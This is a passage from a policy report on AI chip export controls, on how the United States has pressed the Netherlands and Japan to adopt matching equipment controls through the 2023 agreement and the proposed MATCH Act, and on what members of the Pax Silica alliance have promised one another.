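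Chinese state media partly confirm this. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that SMIC's total capacity grew by about 10% in the year to September 2026. This figure covers all kinds of chips, so it is weak evidence about AI processors. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst, told Tao that the most advanced lithography machines were still a bottleneck and that the gap with the best American models could last "for quite some time".

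Other Chinese analysts quoted in the same article were more optimistic about running models than about training them. Huawei and Cambricon chips can already run models for many tasks, and companies that had planned to use H200s for this may now switch to Chinese chips sooner. China could therefore become largely self-sufficient in everyday AI services while still depending on foreign chips to train its best models.

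### Preserving a lead or speeding up self-reliance?

As in the debate over tiers and deals, much depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. Supporters of strict controls focus on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. According to Rhodium, models cannot yet do this without people, but may soon be able to. If the first country with such models gains a decisive advantage, a large lead in 2027 could be worth more than any Chinese progress in chips by 2035. Supporters also argue that the United States can risk slowing its own development for safety only if the controls slow China too.

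Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is a prominent supporter of the controls and warns against letting American computing power help China overtake the United States. It has a commercial interest in them, since it competes with Chinese developers. But CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also argues that the controls are aimed at advanced AI rather than at chips themselves. It says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors and that experts expect the number to reach millions by 2030. If so, a shortage of chips will matter much more to Chinese developers than it did in 2023.

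Opponents doubt that there will be one decisive moment. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). On this view, sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, while controls give them a reason to change supplier and a protected home market. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls have already made China more self-reliant, although it accepts that they have gained time.

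Opponents' answer could also depend on timing. ICLE, an American law-and-economics research centre, quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who expects the restrictions to help China win in the long term unless AI "does something in the short-term". Some sceptics of chip controls want tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The two positions are consistent, because selling chips to China reduces demand for Chinese alternatives and withholding equipment makes those alternatives harder to produce.

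Current models don't show conclusively how far the controls hold China back. The senators' November letter cites estimates that China's best models are six to nine months behind. Opponents of the controls can call this a small gain from four years of restrictions. Supporters can reply that Chinese developers kept up by using American chips. AI Frontiers notes that in one year Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on US hardware, and the controls had barely restricted renting it.

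The next year or two should provide better evidence. The supporters' case would be stronger if the gap between American and Chinese models grew after the new rule took effect, especially if Chinese developers delayed large training runs for lack of chips. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. But American companies are also trying to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. If they succeed, the gap could grow even if the chip controls achieved nothing.

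The opponents' case would be stronger if Chinese firms began training leading models mainly on Chinese chips, made HBM in large quantities or exported AI processors. Opponents would also need to show that the controls caused these changes. Rhodium argues that Beijing is itself trying to do without American chips, so some of the growth would probably happen even if Washington allowed unrestricted sales. The most convincing evidence would be faster Chinese investment and output soon after the United States tightened its rules, and slower growth when it relaxed them.

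### Lost revenue and research

American chipmakers fund research from their sales, so losing the Chinese market could eventually slow their progress. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, examines this danger by modeling a hypothetical in which US chip firms lose almost all access to China. The report acknowledges that the actual controls are much narrower, so its results cannot show what the present controls on AI chips cost.

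The controls probably cost chipmakers little during a shortage, because other customers will buy the chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on building data centres. The loss would grow if supply caught up with demand. Unsold chips or cuts in research spending would support the opponents' argument, but falling sales to China alone would not.

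The US government also loses revenue, because it arranged to collect a 25% tariff on H200 sales by routing the chips through the United States. If the tariff applied to the whole $2.4 billion, it would have raised $600 million in one quarter.

The controls would also reduce American influence if other countries built on Chinese technology instead. This was not yet a serious danger in late 2025, when Huawei could not meet demand at home and was not exporting AI chips. Selling American chips also does not guarantee that buyers will use American models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the data centres that strengthen America's position in chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread.

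### Why allies pay part of the cost

Many of the companies that lose business are in allied or friendly countries. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Super Micro, two American server makers, have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver existing orders, so even a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers can lose its delivery. Some data centres with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

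Singapore has nevertheless cooperated. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country did not want companies to use it as "a conduit" for getting round US controls. But US policy can change suddenly. On 20 November, Trump said the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries". This went far beyond the new rule, and he added that he had not briefed his officials.

Allied makers of HBM and chipmaking equipment also give up sales to China. ASML made a third of its 2025 sales there, so further limits would cost it far more than they would cost most American AI companies. Allies may suffer too if China retaliates by restricting mineral exports. They gain some security from slowing China's progress in AI, but most of the commercial benefit of a lead in AI goes to American companies.

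Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises US policies that assume other governments will readily trade sovereignty for American technology. American chip sales to China make it even harder to persuade those governments. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, defended the H200 approvals at the same foreign press briefing where he presented Pax Silica, the US-led chip alliance. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reports that he thought the administration had "struck the right balance" between innovation and the spread of US technology. If Washington asked a Dutch minister to stop a sale of DUV machines, the minister could reasonably ask why Nvidia may sell processors to Tencent while the US Treasury takes a quarter of the price.

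Washington can answer that a chip adds to China's computing power once and then ages, while a lithography machine can help make new chips for many years. Rhodium's figures for 2030 depend heavily on Chinese production, which supports treating the two differently. But this policy would let Nvidia keep earning money in China while ASML and Tokyo Electron gave up sales. American equipment makers such as Applied Materials would lose business too, but that would not help the Dutch minister explain the decision at home.

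## How have allies been brought to apply the same controls?

The United States can stop American companies from selling chipmaking machines to China, but this achieves little if a Dutch or Japanese company sells China similar ones. Suppose Chinese chipmakers want 100 etching machines and would normally buy half from an American company and half from a Japanese one. If only the United States bans sales, the American company loses 50 orders. If the Japanese company fills those orders, China still gets all 100 machines, and Japan would give up 100 sales by joining the ban, rather than the 50 it would have given up by acting at the same time as the United States.

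Trade officials call it backfilling when foreign companies supply what another country's export controls block. The United States tried to limit it in October 2022 by choosing to control 11 types of advanced equipment that had no foreign substitute. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace this equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Companies in those countries had stayed out of these markets because winning a small share from American firms would have cost billions. A large Chinese market with no American competitors could have made the investment worthwhile, and the new products might later have taken sales from American firms elsewhere.

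Lithography posed a different problem because the United States had hardly any products of its own to withhold. Dutch and Japanese companies together had more than 99% of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019. The United States could restrict those machines only by persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments or by using its control over American parts and technology.

### The January 2023 agreement

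The United States imposed its October 2022 export controls alone for two reasons, according to CSIS. Chinese companies, expecting new controls, were buying equipment as fast as they could, and a long negotiation would have given them more time to stockpile. Washington also wanted to show allies that it would not ask them to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

The Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the US controls in late January 2023, less than four months after the United States announced them. None of the three governments published the terms, and some officials preferred to call the deal an "understanding". CSIS suggests that they kept quiet to make Chinese retaliation less likely. People who knew the terms told CSIS that they covered advanced lithography and included a commitment not to sell China replacements for the American equipment it could no longer buy.

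The Dutch government had already stopped licensing sales of EUV machines to China in 2019, so the main addition was immersion DUV. This is the most advanced form of the older kind of lithography, and it uses a film of water between the lens and the silicon to help print finer lines. The Netherlands published its new licence requirement in June 2023 and brought it into force in September. Japan's rules took effect in July and covered 23 types of equipment, including machines for lithography, cleaning, deposition and etching.

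The first of two large gaps in these rules was older machines. The Dutch rule initially covered only ASML's newer immersion models, so the company could still sell two earlier ones without a Dutch licence. In October 2023 BIS claimed control over exports of those two models to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government added them to its own list in September 2024, after which ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington for a licence. Less advanced DUV machines, which do not use immersion, remained largely outside the controls.

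The second gap was servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, including equipment the companies can no longer sell there. US rules bar the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from doing this, and treat spare parts and expert advice much like the machines themselves.

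Chinese companies also had months to buy before the allied rules took effect. ASML's results show that China's share of its machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second and 46% in the third. The rise came partly from stockpiling and partly from ASML filling old Chinese orders after customers elsewhere postponed theirs. The machines will last for many years. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which supports tighter controls, says China has imported hundreds of Dutch immersion machines. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it needs immersion machines to make Huawei's 7-nanometre AI chips.

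### Why not use the Wassenaar Arrangement?

The three governments negotiated separately because they could not have agreed on these controls through the existing international body, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members, more than 40 countries, agree on which weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) their national laws should control. It replaced CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc.

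CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* explains why Wassenaar was unsuitable. Every member, including Russia, has to approve a new item. Members can usually add items only once a year, and an addition can take up to three years even when conditions are favourable, which is longer than a generation of AI chips. Wassenaar's founding document also rules out measures directed against any state or group of states, so members could not have adopted a control aimed only at China even if Russia had agreed.

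Like-minded countries have begun to agree on controls without Russia, an approach officials call "Wassenaar minus one". This lets them settle on the same technical description of a machine, but each country still has to control it under its own law.

### What allied governments can do under their own laws

The table summarises CSIS's comparison of these laws. Germany is grouped with the Netherlands because both rely on the same EU regulation.

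| | Control a new product | Restrict a named company | Control a product because of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, through the Entity List | Yes, including use in making advanced chips |
| EU institutions | No, member states decide | Only through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses, possibly more |
| Netherlands and Germany | Yes, for public security or human rights | Only through sanctions | Same as the EU |
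| Japan | Yes, under a 1949 trade law | Yes, if it is linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| South Korea and Taiwan | Generally yes | Yes, but with narrower powers than the United States | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses |

Allied governments can put a lithography machine on a control list without waiting for agreement under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Netherlands did this in 2023 under Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation, and Germany could use the same article for mirrors or laser amplifiers. The European Commission can't order either country to act, so a Dutch ban does not automatically apply to a German supplier.

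Allies find it harder than the United States does to stop ordinary goods from reaching a particular factory. BIS can do so by putting SMIC on the Entity List, whereas the Netherlands would have to list each sensitive product or persuade the EU to impose sanctions on the company. CSIS found in early 2025 that no ally had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies as the United States had, but Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own entity list that June.

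No ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Most also lack a counterpart to the US Persons Rule, which lets BIS stop Americans from helping an advanced Chinese chip factory even if all the equipment is foreign. Without such a rule, servicing is especially hard to control, because an engineer can often repair a machine without exporting anything on a control list.

CSIS concludes that weak laws only partly explain the differences between allied and American controls. Governments also need enough staff to enforce their rules and the will to use their powers. Dutch officials can refuse licences for a listed machine more often without a new law, and the government may not have to publish the change. Whether to refuse more is mainly a political decision.

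### The MATCH Act

Members of both houses of Congress introduced a bill in April 2026 to force that decision. The House version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, is more coercive. Under the April text, US officials would have 60 days after enactment to list the equipment and Chinese factories concerned, and would start negotiating with allies immediately. After 150 days, they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted the required controls, or name those that had not.

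For the named countries, the United States would impose the controls itself. It could claim jurisdiction over their machines or restrict the use of essential American components, such as the Cymer light sources in ASML's machines. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if allies were taking "concrete, verifiable steps".

If the April text became law on 1 January 2027, allies would have 150 days to comply, until 31 May, or until 29 August with the extension. In 2023 the Netherlands took about five months to publish a narrower rule that it had already agreed to, and about two more to bring it into force. The Netherlands probably could not finish within 150 days unless it started before the bill passed.

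The bill would cover equipment that China and other countries of concern cannot make in large numbers and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. At a minimum, this includes:

- all immersion DUV machines, however old or imprecise
- tools for making the vertical connections through silicon that link the layers of HBM
- cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures
- tools for depositing cobalt

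Allies would have to refuse to export this equipment to anywhere in China or service it there, except at existing factories that foreign companies own and run, so Samsung's memory factory in Xi'an could keep operating. A second set of controls would apply to advanced Chinese factories and to every plant belonging to certain companies, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It would cover listed equipment, almost any product containing an American chip or American technology, and the servicing of those products.

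This second requirement would be hard to meet under allied law. The Netherlands could meet much of the first by listing more machines and refusing licences, and the bill accepts other policies with "the same practical effect". But it would need powers over named companies to deny ordinary parts to all of SMIC's plants, including those making only older types of chips, and EU countries currently have such powers only through sanctions. Germany could face the same difficulty, because the bill's definition of equipment includes components.

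Supporters mainly argue that China benefits from the differences between national rules and that American companies lose business without much gain in security. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim Ricketts Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts says the current arrangement "puts American companies last". This is a fair complaint about servicing, which ChinaTalk says can provide up to 25% of an equipment company's income. CNAS (2026) says closing the gaps is necessary to preserve the American lead in computing power.

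### Could China keep its machines running?

The bill's effect would depend largely on whether Chinese factories could manage without foreign service teams. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. ChinaTalk cites experts who think all the machines would stop working within a year without this help, but its author is sceptical. Most of the engineers are Chinese and live in China, so Chinese chipmakers could hire them if the foreign companies left.

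Spare parts would be harder to replace. A DUV machine regularly needs new components for its laser, which usually come from Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might supply alternatives, and unauthorised dealers already sell parts for many kinds of chipmaking equipment. China's etching and deposition tools are at or near the level needed for advanced chips, but its lithography machines are much further behind, so losing Dutch parts would probably do more damage than losing Japanese etching tools.

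A servicing ban would be more likely to reduce Chinese chip output gradually than to stop it. That could still matter a great deal for AI, because Huawei already has too few usable advanced chips and factories produce fewer of them when their machines are unreliable.

### Dutch objections and the vote in Congress

According to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026), ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 33% in 2025. Up to $9 billion in sales is at risk from the bill, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's third-quarter sales were €11.7 billion. At that pace, 20% of annual sales would be about €9.4 billion, so the bill threatens most of the company's Chinese business. ASML might sell some of the machines elsewhere while demand is strong, but it could not similarly replace income from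 servicing machines already in China.

The Dutch government objects even more strongly to the United States making the decision. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament in November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He had gone to Washington for talks in June, and NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes him as mainly irritated afterwards. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June too.

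The dispute has since reached higher levels of government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that the Dutch government considers the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. In early December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

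Semafor reported in August that the White House also opposed the bill, along with two other chip bills. But the Senate Banking Committee chairman backed all three for the defence bill, a significant endorsement according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico.

On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until the following year. But later that day, a senior House Republican released a defence bill that included the act. According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in several advanced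 tools that companies may now export to China. The House could vote on the bill within days, and the April provisions on deadlines and servicing may not all survive.

### Persuasion and exemptions

ChinaTalk's claim that years of negotiation have achieved little seems too harsh. The Netherlands stopped EUV sales to China in 2019, joined the 2023 agreement and extended its controls in 2024, all without any law like the MATCH Act. The refusal to sell EUV machines is probably the most valuable allied control, because it has kept SMIC from following TSMC to more advanced processes. The 2023 agreement also caused little public resentment between the governments.

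Negotiation was slower and less complete than Washington wanted, and it did little to restrict servicing. The Dutch and Japanese were also under pressure, since they knew the United States could try to restrict machines containing American parts. But they could present the resulting rules at home as their own decisions. The American case was also easier to accept in 2023, when the United States was giving up some of its own sales, than after it approved H200 sales to China.

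Exemptions give allies a more concrete reason to adopt equivalent rules. When BIS extended its control over foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, but not those from South Korea or Taiwan. A Dutch company could then deal mainly with its own government, while a Korean competitor might need an American licence for a similar machine. The United States gave up some direct control in return for Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

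The exemption in the MATCH Act is weaker. If an ally adopted all the required controls after the United States had imposed its own, US officials could lift the American controls but would not have to. If officials later found that the ally had relaxed its rules, they would have to restore the American controls within 60 days. An ally would have more reason to comply if the bill also required officials to lift the controls by a fixed date.

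The United States has also exempted some allied-owned factories in China. After October 2022 it gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year permits to keep buying American equipment for their plants there. The permits spared the companies an immediate loss, but they lasted only a year, and a chip factory takes years to pay for itself. A senior US official also said in February 2023 that Washington would probably cap how advanced those plants could become. The MATCH Act's exception for existing factories would be more useful to these companies because it would not expire each year.

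### Compensation and compulsion

Compensation is the least tested method. The United States has no public scheme to pay Dutch or Japanese equipment makers for sales lost in China. The Senate version of the MATCH Act emphasizes "positive incentives" more, according to ChinaTalk, while the House version only requires officials to describe possible incentives to Congress.

Full compensation would be expensive. ASML made a net profit of €5 billion on sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter, a margin of about 43%. If it lost $9 billion of Chinese sales a year at that margin, and sold none of the machines elsewhere, it would lose about $3.8 billion in annual profit. The loss would total $19 billion for ASML alone over the five years before the April bill expires. Cheaper options might include guaranteed orders from American chip factories or joint research funding. None of these would resolve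 Sjoerdsma's objection about who decides, or protect Dutch companies if China retaliated.

The United States has been most successful at compelling foreign companies when their governments did not resist. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei after BIS extended its rules in 2020, and Taiwan publicly supported the American controls of October 2022. In 1982, by contrast, President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries, with little consultation, to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. West European governments told companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

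ChinaTalk sees important differences between the pipeline case and the MATCH Act. Washington has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan for years, and both countries have tacitly accepted American action against the smuggling of banned tools through other countries. West European governments considered the pipeline important for their energy security, whereas the MATCH Act mainly threatens the income of particular companies. ChinaTalk expects the act to cause less anger than President Trump's threats to annex Greenland.

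That may be right about the immediate reaction, but the bill is eroding goodwill even before Congress has passed it. The United States still needs Dutch officials to check customers, share information and investigate smuggling, and they could do the minimum without openly defying American law. If ASML did defy it, the obvious punishment would be to cut the company off from American technology. ASML would then struggle to build EUV machines for TSMC and Intel, and Nvidia would soon have fewer chips to sell.

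## What have the members of Pax Silica promised one another?

Pax Silica, the US-led alliance on AI supply chains, rests on a declaration of 18 sentences. Only one deals directly with giving partners access to technology, and in it the signatories say they will try to provide that access. The Netherlands joined in June 2026, two months after members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which could override Dutch decisions on what ASML sells to China. Membership gives the Dutch no legal protection against that bill.

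### The declaration, sentence by sentence

The full text appears in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The table sorts the declaration's sentences by main verb.

| Kind of sentence | Number | Main verbs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared belief | 9 | recognize, believe, understand | "a reliable supply chain is indispensable to our mutual economic security" |
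| Aim or intention | 8 | affirm, declare, encourage, seek, support, intend, pursue | "We seek to build and deploy trusted information networks" |
| Undertaking to try | 1 | will endeavor | Access for trusted partners |
| Firm obligation | 0 | | |

Some of this sorting required judgement. For instance, the first sentence affirms a "shared commitment" to advance prosperity, technological progress and economic security. The table lists this as an aim because it is too general for anyone to show that a government had broken it.

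The Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* differs from the Australian version by one phrase, and the difference does not matter to chip buyers. In the Lithuanian version, the members intend to work on "enhancing" investment security rather than "cooperating on" it.

The Elcano Royal Institute calls the declaration non-binding and says it introduces no new semiconductor policies. The wording supports both points.

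### An undertaking to try

The members' key promise is that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". This falls well short of a guarantee, because they promise only to try. The declaration also does not define "trusted partners", or state that every signatory is one or that a country remains one after a dispute with Washington.

The term "access" is just as vague. Members offer access to the "full stack" of technology shaping the AI economy, which presumably includes chips, since an earlier sentence lists "compute and semiconductors" among the areas for partnership. But they set no quantity, price or delivery date.

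If BIS refused to license the sale of 400 B200s to a Singaporean start-up, Singapore could complain that a fellow member had denied it access. The United States could answer that American cloud companies in Singapore may import the same chips without a country licence, and that the start-up can rent them. Both governments would be using "access" in a normal sense, and the declaration gives no way to decide between them.

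The Pax Silica declaration lacks several provisions, most of which a binding promise would need. It has no rule on cut-offs, so a member may refuse a licence or order a company to stop servicing machines without giving notice, consulting the country affected or paying compensation. It also has no rule for sharing scarce goods in a shortage, no committee or procedure for disputes, and no explanation of how a country joins, leaves or loses its membership.

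A government that wanted to restrict supply could even cite the members' statement that they "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their own policies on sensitive technologies. The United States could use it when asking the Netherlands to limit ASML's sales. The Dutch could cite the sentence about access in reply, but neither government could claim that the other had broken a rule.

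### Who has signed

Published lists of the founding members disagree. Elcano includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven countries. The Australian government's page names seven. The alliance then grew as follows:

- **12 December 2025:** The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom sign in Washington.
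- **12 January 2026:** Qatar becomes the eighth member, according to MeriTalk.
- **February 2026:** India joins during an AI summit in New Delhi, as reported in Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026).
- **Between mid-January and June 2026:** Finland, Greece, Norway, the Philippines, Sweden and the UAE join. They bring the total to the 15 members listed in the Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica*.
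- **23 June 2026:** The Netherlands announces that it is joining, and its trade minister signs during the same visit to the United States. The Dutch government (2026) gives the month as July in its announcement, but this must be a slip, because it describes the European Commission's signature as still to come.
- **25 June 2026:** The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announces that it has signed on behalf of the EU.

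The State Department named ten new signatories that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Besides the Netherlands and the EU, they included Argentina, Costa Rica, Germany and Kazakhstan, which are also on the membership list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Adding ten to the Lowy Institute's count of 15 gives 25, which matches the number of signatories for August in ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

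The AI Opportunity Statement, another 2026 document, has 35 signatories and is easy to confuse with the original declaration. Estonia signed the statement on 25 June but became only an observer of Pax Silica, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). The Lithuanian Government Chancellery's *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026) records that Lithuania's foreign ministry proposed joining in August.

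Taiwan, where TSMC is based, takes part but has not signed, so its government has not even promised to try. The EU has signed, but its member states decide on export licences, which limits what its signature means for chip supplies.

### Money and projects

The largest sum the United States has announced is $250 million for a Pax Silica Fund to support critical minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. The State Department said on 26 March that it intended to work with Congress to allocate this money from foreign assistance. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish from the records it examined how much, if any, the government has since appropriated or spent.

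Even if the government spends all of it, $250 million is a small sum in this industry, enough for about one EUV lithography machine at the lower end of ASML's price range. The department also hopes to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. Their money could matter far more than the American contribution, since two members, Qatar and the UAE, have very large funds.

At a second summit, in June, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the initiative, announced Pax Pass, a scheme to speed up shipments of valuable AI equipment, starting in Panama. The summit's package also included $50 million of US foreign assistance and the Foundry School, a training programme with Stanford University, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

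The plans for Panama are the most advanced. On 12 August the State Department invited bids for a cargo-checking platform there called the Silicon Highway, which closely resembles Pax Pass. The system would use cryptography to verify that a shipment matches its documents, use AI to estimate the risk that something is wrong, and let low-risk cargo through faster. Customs officers would still make the decisions under their own country's law.

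Applicants had eight days to bid. The department offered up to $50 million for the pilot and a possible extension to other countries, though the public listing gives the programme's estimated total funding as $0. By 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to verify that anyone had received an award or started work.

If it works, the platform could help customs officers find smuggled servers and save honest exporters some time. It would not help a buyer who has no licence or whose supplier has sold out. Companies that fail to qualify as trusted shippers might wait longer than they do now. Bureaucracy Times notes that the proposal does not settle how these companies could correct an error.

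A planned industrial hub in the Philippines would cover an area of about 3,000 football fields. Focal News, a local American outlet, reports in *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026) that tens of thousands of people have protested against the hub.

### The memory shortage

The 2026 memory chip shortage is a good test of what membership is worth, because all three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are based in founding member countries. But large customers have secured much of the supply in advance.

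If the South Korean government told SK Hynix and Samsung to serve Korean data centres first, an Australian company might lose its delivery. Australia could remind Seoul of its promise to "endeavor" to provide access, and Seoul could reply that it had tried but there was not enough memory for everyone. The Australian company would have to negotiate with the manufacturers like any other customer.

None of the projects above would share out existing memory. The fund might help pay for new production, which takes years to build. Elcano suggests that an alliance like this could set up shared reserves and supply insurance, which would be more useful in a shortage, but the declaration mentions neither.

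### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten members went a little further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE, so neither the EU nor any of its member states took part. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) describes a common framework for identifying the technologies and infrastructure that the members want to protect, including software, components, manufacturing know-how, ports, energy networks and communications systems.

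The signatories also proposed five working groups, on:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in major industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- secure industrial and logistics hubs
- security and resilience

The supply-chain group would be the natural place to discuss shortages and cut-offs, but so far it is only a proposal. Bureaucracy Times points out that the declaration leaves open how the members will carry out their commitments.

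This second text sounds more like a mutual promise. The signatories affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all", and recognise the importance of dealing with economic coercion and supply disruptions. But the dangers in the Times of Oman's account are mainly theft, illicit transfers and hostile control. The members expect to keep access to technology by diversifying their suppliers, and no clause in that account obliges one member to keep supplying another.

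This gave Singapore, a founding member, little protection. It signed its second declaration with the United States on 15 November. Whatever the security case for BIS's new country licences, they took effect on 19 November and ended licence-free access for Singapore's own companies.

### Coalition or hierarchy?

According to the Atlantic Council, Pax Silica aims to build a coalition of trusted partners that can compete with China on AI supply chains. By Elcano's figures, China mines 69% of the world's rare earths and refines almost 90% of them. No member could replace that supply alone, but Australia can offer the others minerals, Japan ultra-pure materials and the Gulf states capital. Even if the members build alternatives, Elcano expects some dependence on China to last at least another decade.

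Some supporters also want to see results. The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* asks whether the initiative will change investment and supply or remain a well-meant declaration. The Lowy Institute calls the first summit "clear on purpose yet vague on implementation", but sees the vagueness as a chance for Australia to shape what follows.

Elcano sees the alliance as a hierarchy in which Washington divides countries into allies, which help to build the technology, and clients, which may buy it on American terms. In Elcano's account, allies get priority in a crisis, and the United States decides how fully each country may take part and tries to prevent a new ASML or TSMC from emerging outside its system. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a similar view in India, where some commentators called Pax Silica a "club" whose members could enforce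 chokepoints.

Parts of Elcano's account are now out of date. Elcano attributed India's absence to a lack of frontier chip technology, but India joined within about two months of the launch. Costa Rica and Kazakhstan have since joined too, and neither makes advanced chips. The declaration contains no rule giving allies priority in a crisis, so a signatory that counted on one would be taking a considerable risk.

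The claim that Washington decides who gets access is more convincing, but that power comes from American export controls, which existed before the alliance and apply to members and non-members. Pax Silica does not limit it. Washington may also attach conditions that are not in the original declaration. Stanciuc (2026) reported in The Next Web in August that the US had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement and Pax Silica not to join China's rival AI framework as well, a choice the declaration does not require members to make.

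China's state-run press objects to the alliance as a whole. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls it "an exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. The declaration bans no sales, so "blockading" describes it poorly, though several members' export controls do restrict what China can buy.

American officials present the alliance as practical and voluntary. When India joined, Helberg said "we say no to weaponised dependency". In June he called Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). Avoiding bureaucracy probably helped 25 signatories join so quickly, but it also leaves a member with a complaint no institution to take it to. According to Carnegie, the State Department has consistently described the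 initiative as more about AI than semiconductors.

European governments mainly cite their own interests as reasons for joining. The Commission argues that international cooperation will contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty", and it signed shortly after adopting a package to strengthen Europe's own chip supply. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, said membership would strengthen his country's trading position and economic security. Five months later he told parliament that the Netherlands would not let Washington dictate ASML's exports.

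## When have governments cut off friendly countries?

The Pax Silica declaration does not stop one member from cutting off another. How much this matters depends on how often friendly governments cut each other off and how much damage that does. Four recent episodes give some evidence, although none involved advanced AI chips. The closest case for those chips is the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited some allies' purchases, but BIS never enforced it.

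### Japan's chemicals for South Korea, 2019

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced stricter licensing of three chemicals that South Korean companies use to make chips and screens. Hydrogen fluoride etches and cleans silicon wafers, photoresist is the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, and fluorinated polyimide goes into displays. Japan still allowed exports of all three, but from 4 July exporters that had used one bulk licence for many shipments had to apply separately for each contract, and officials could refuse.

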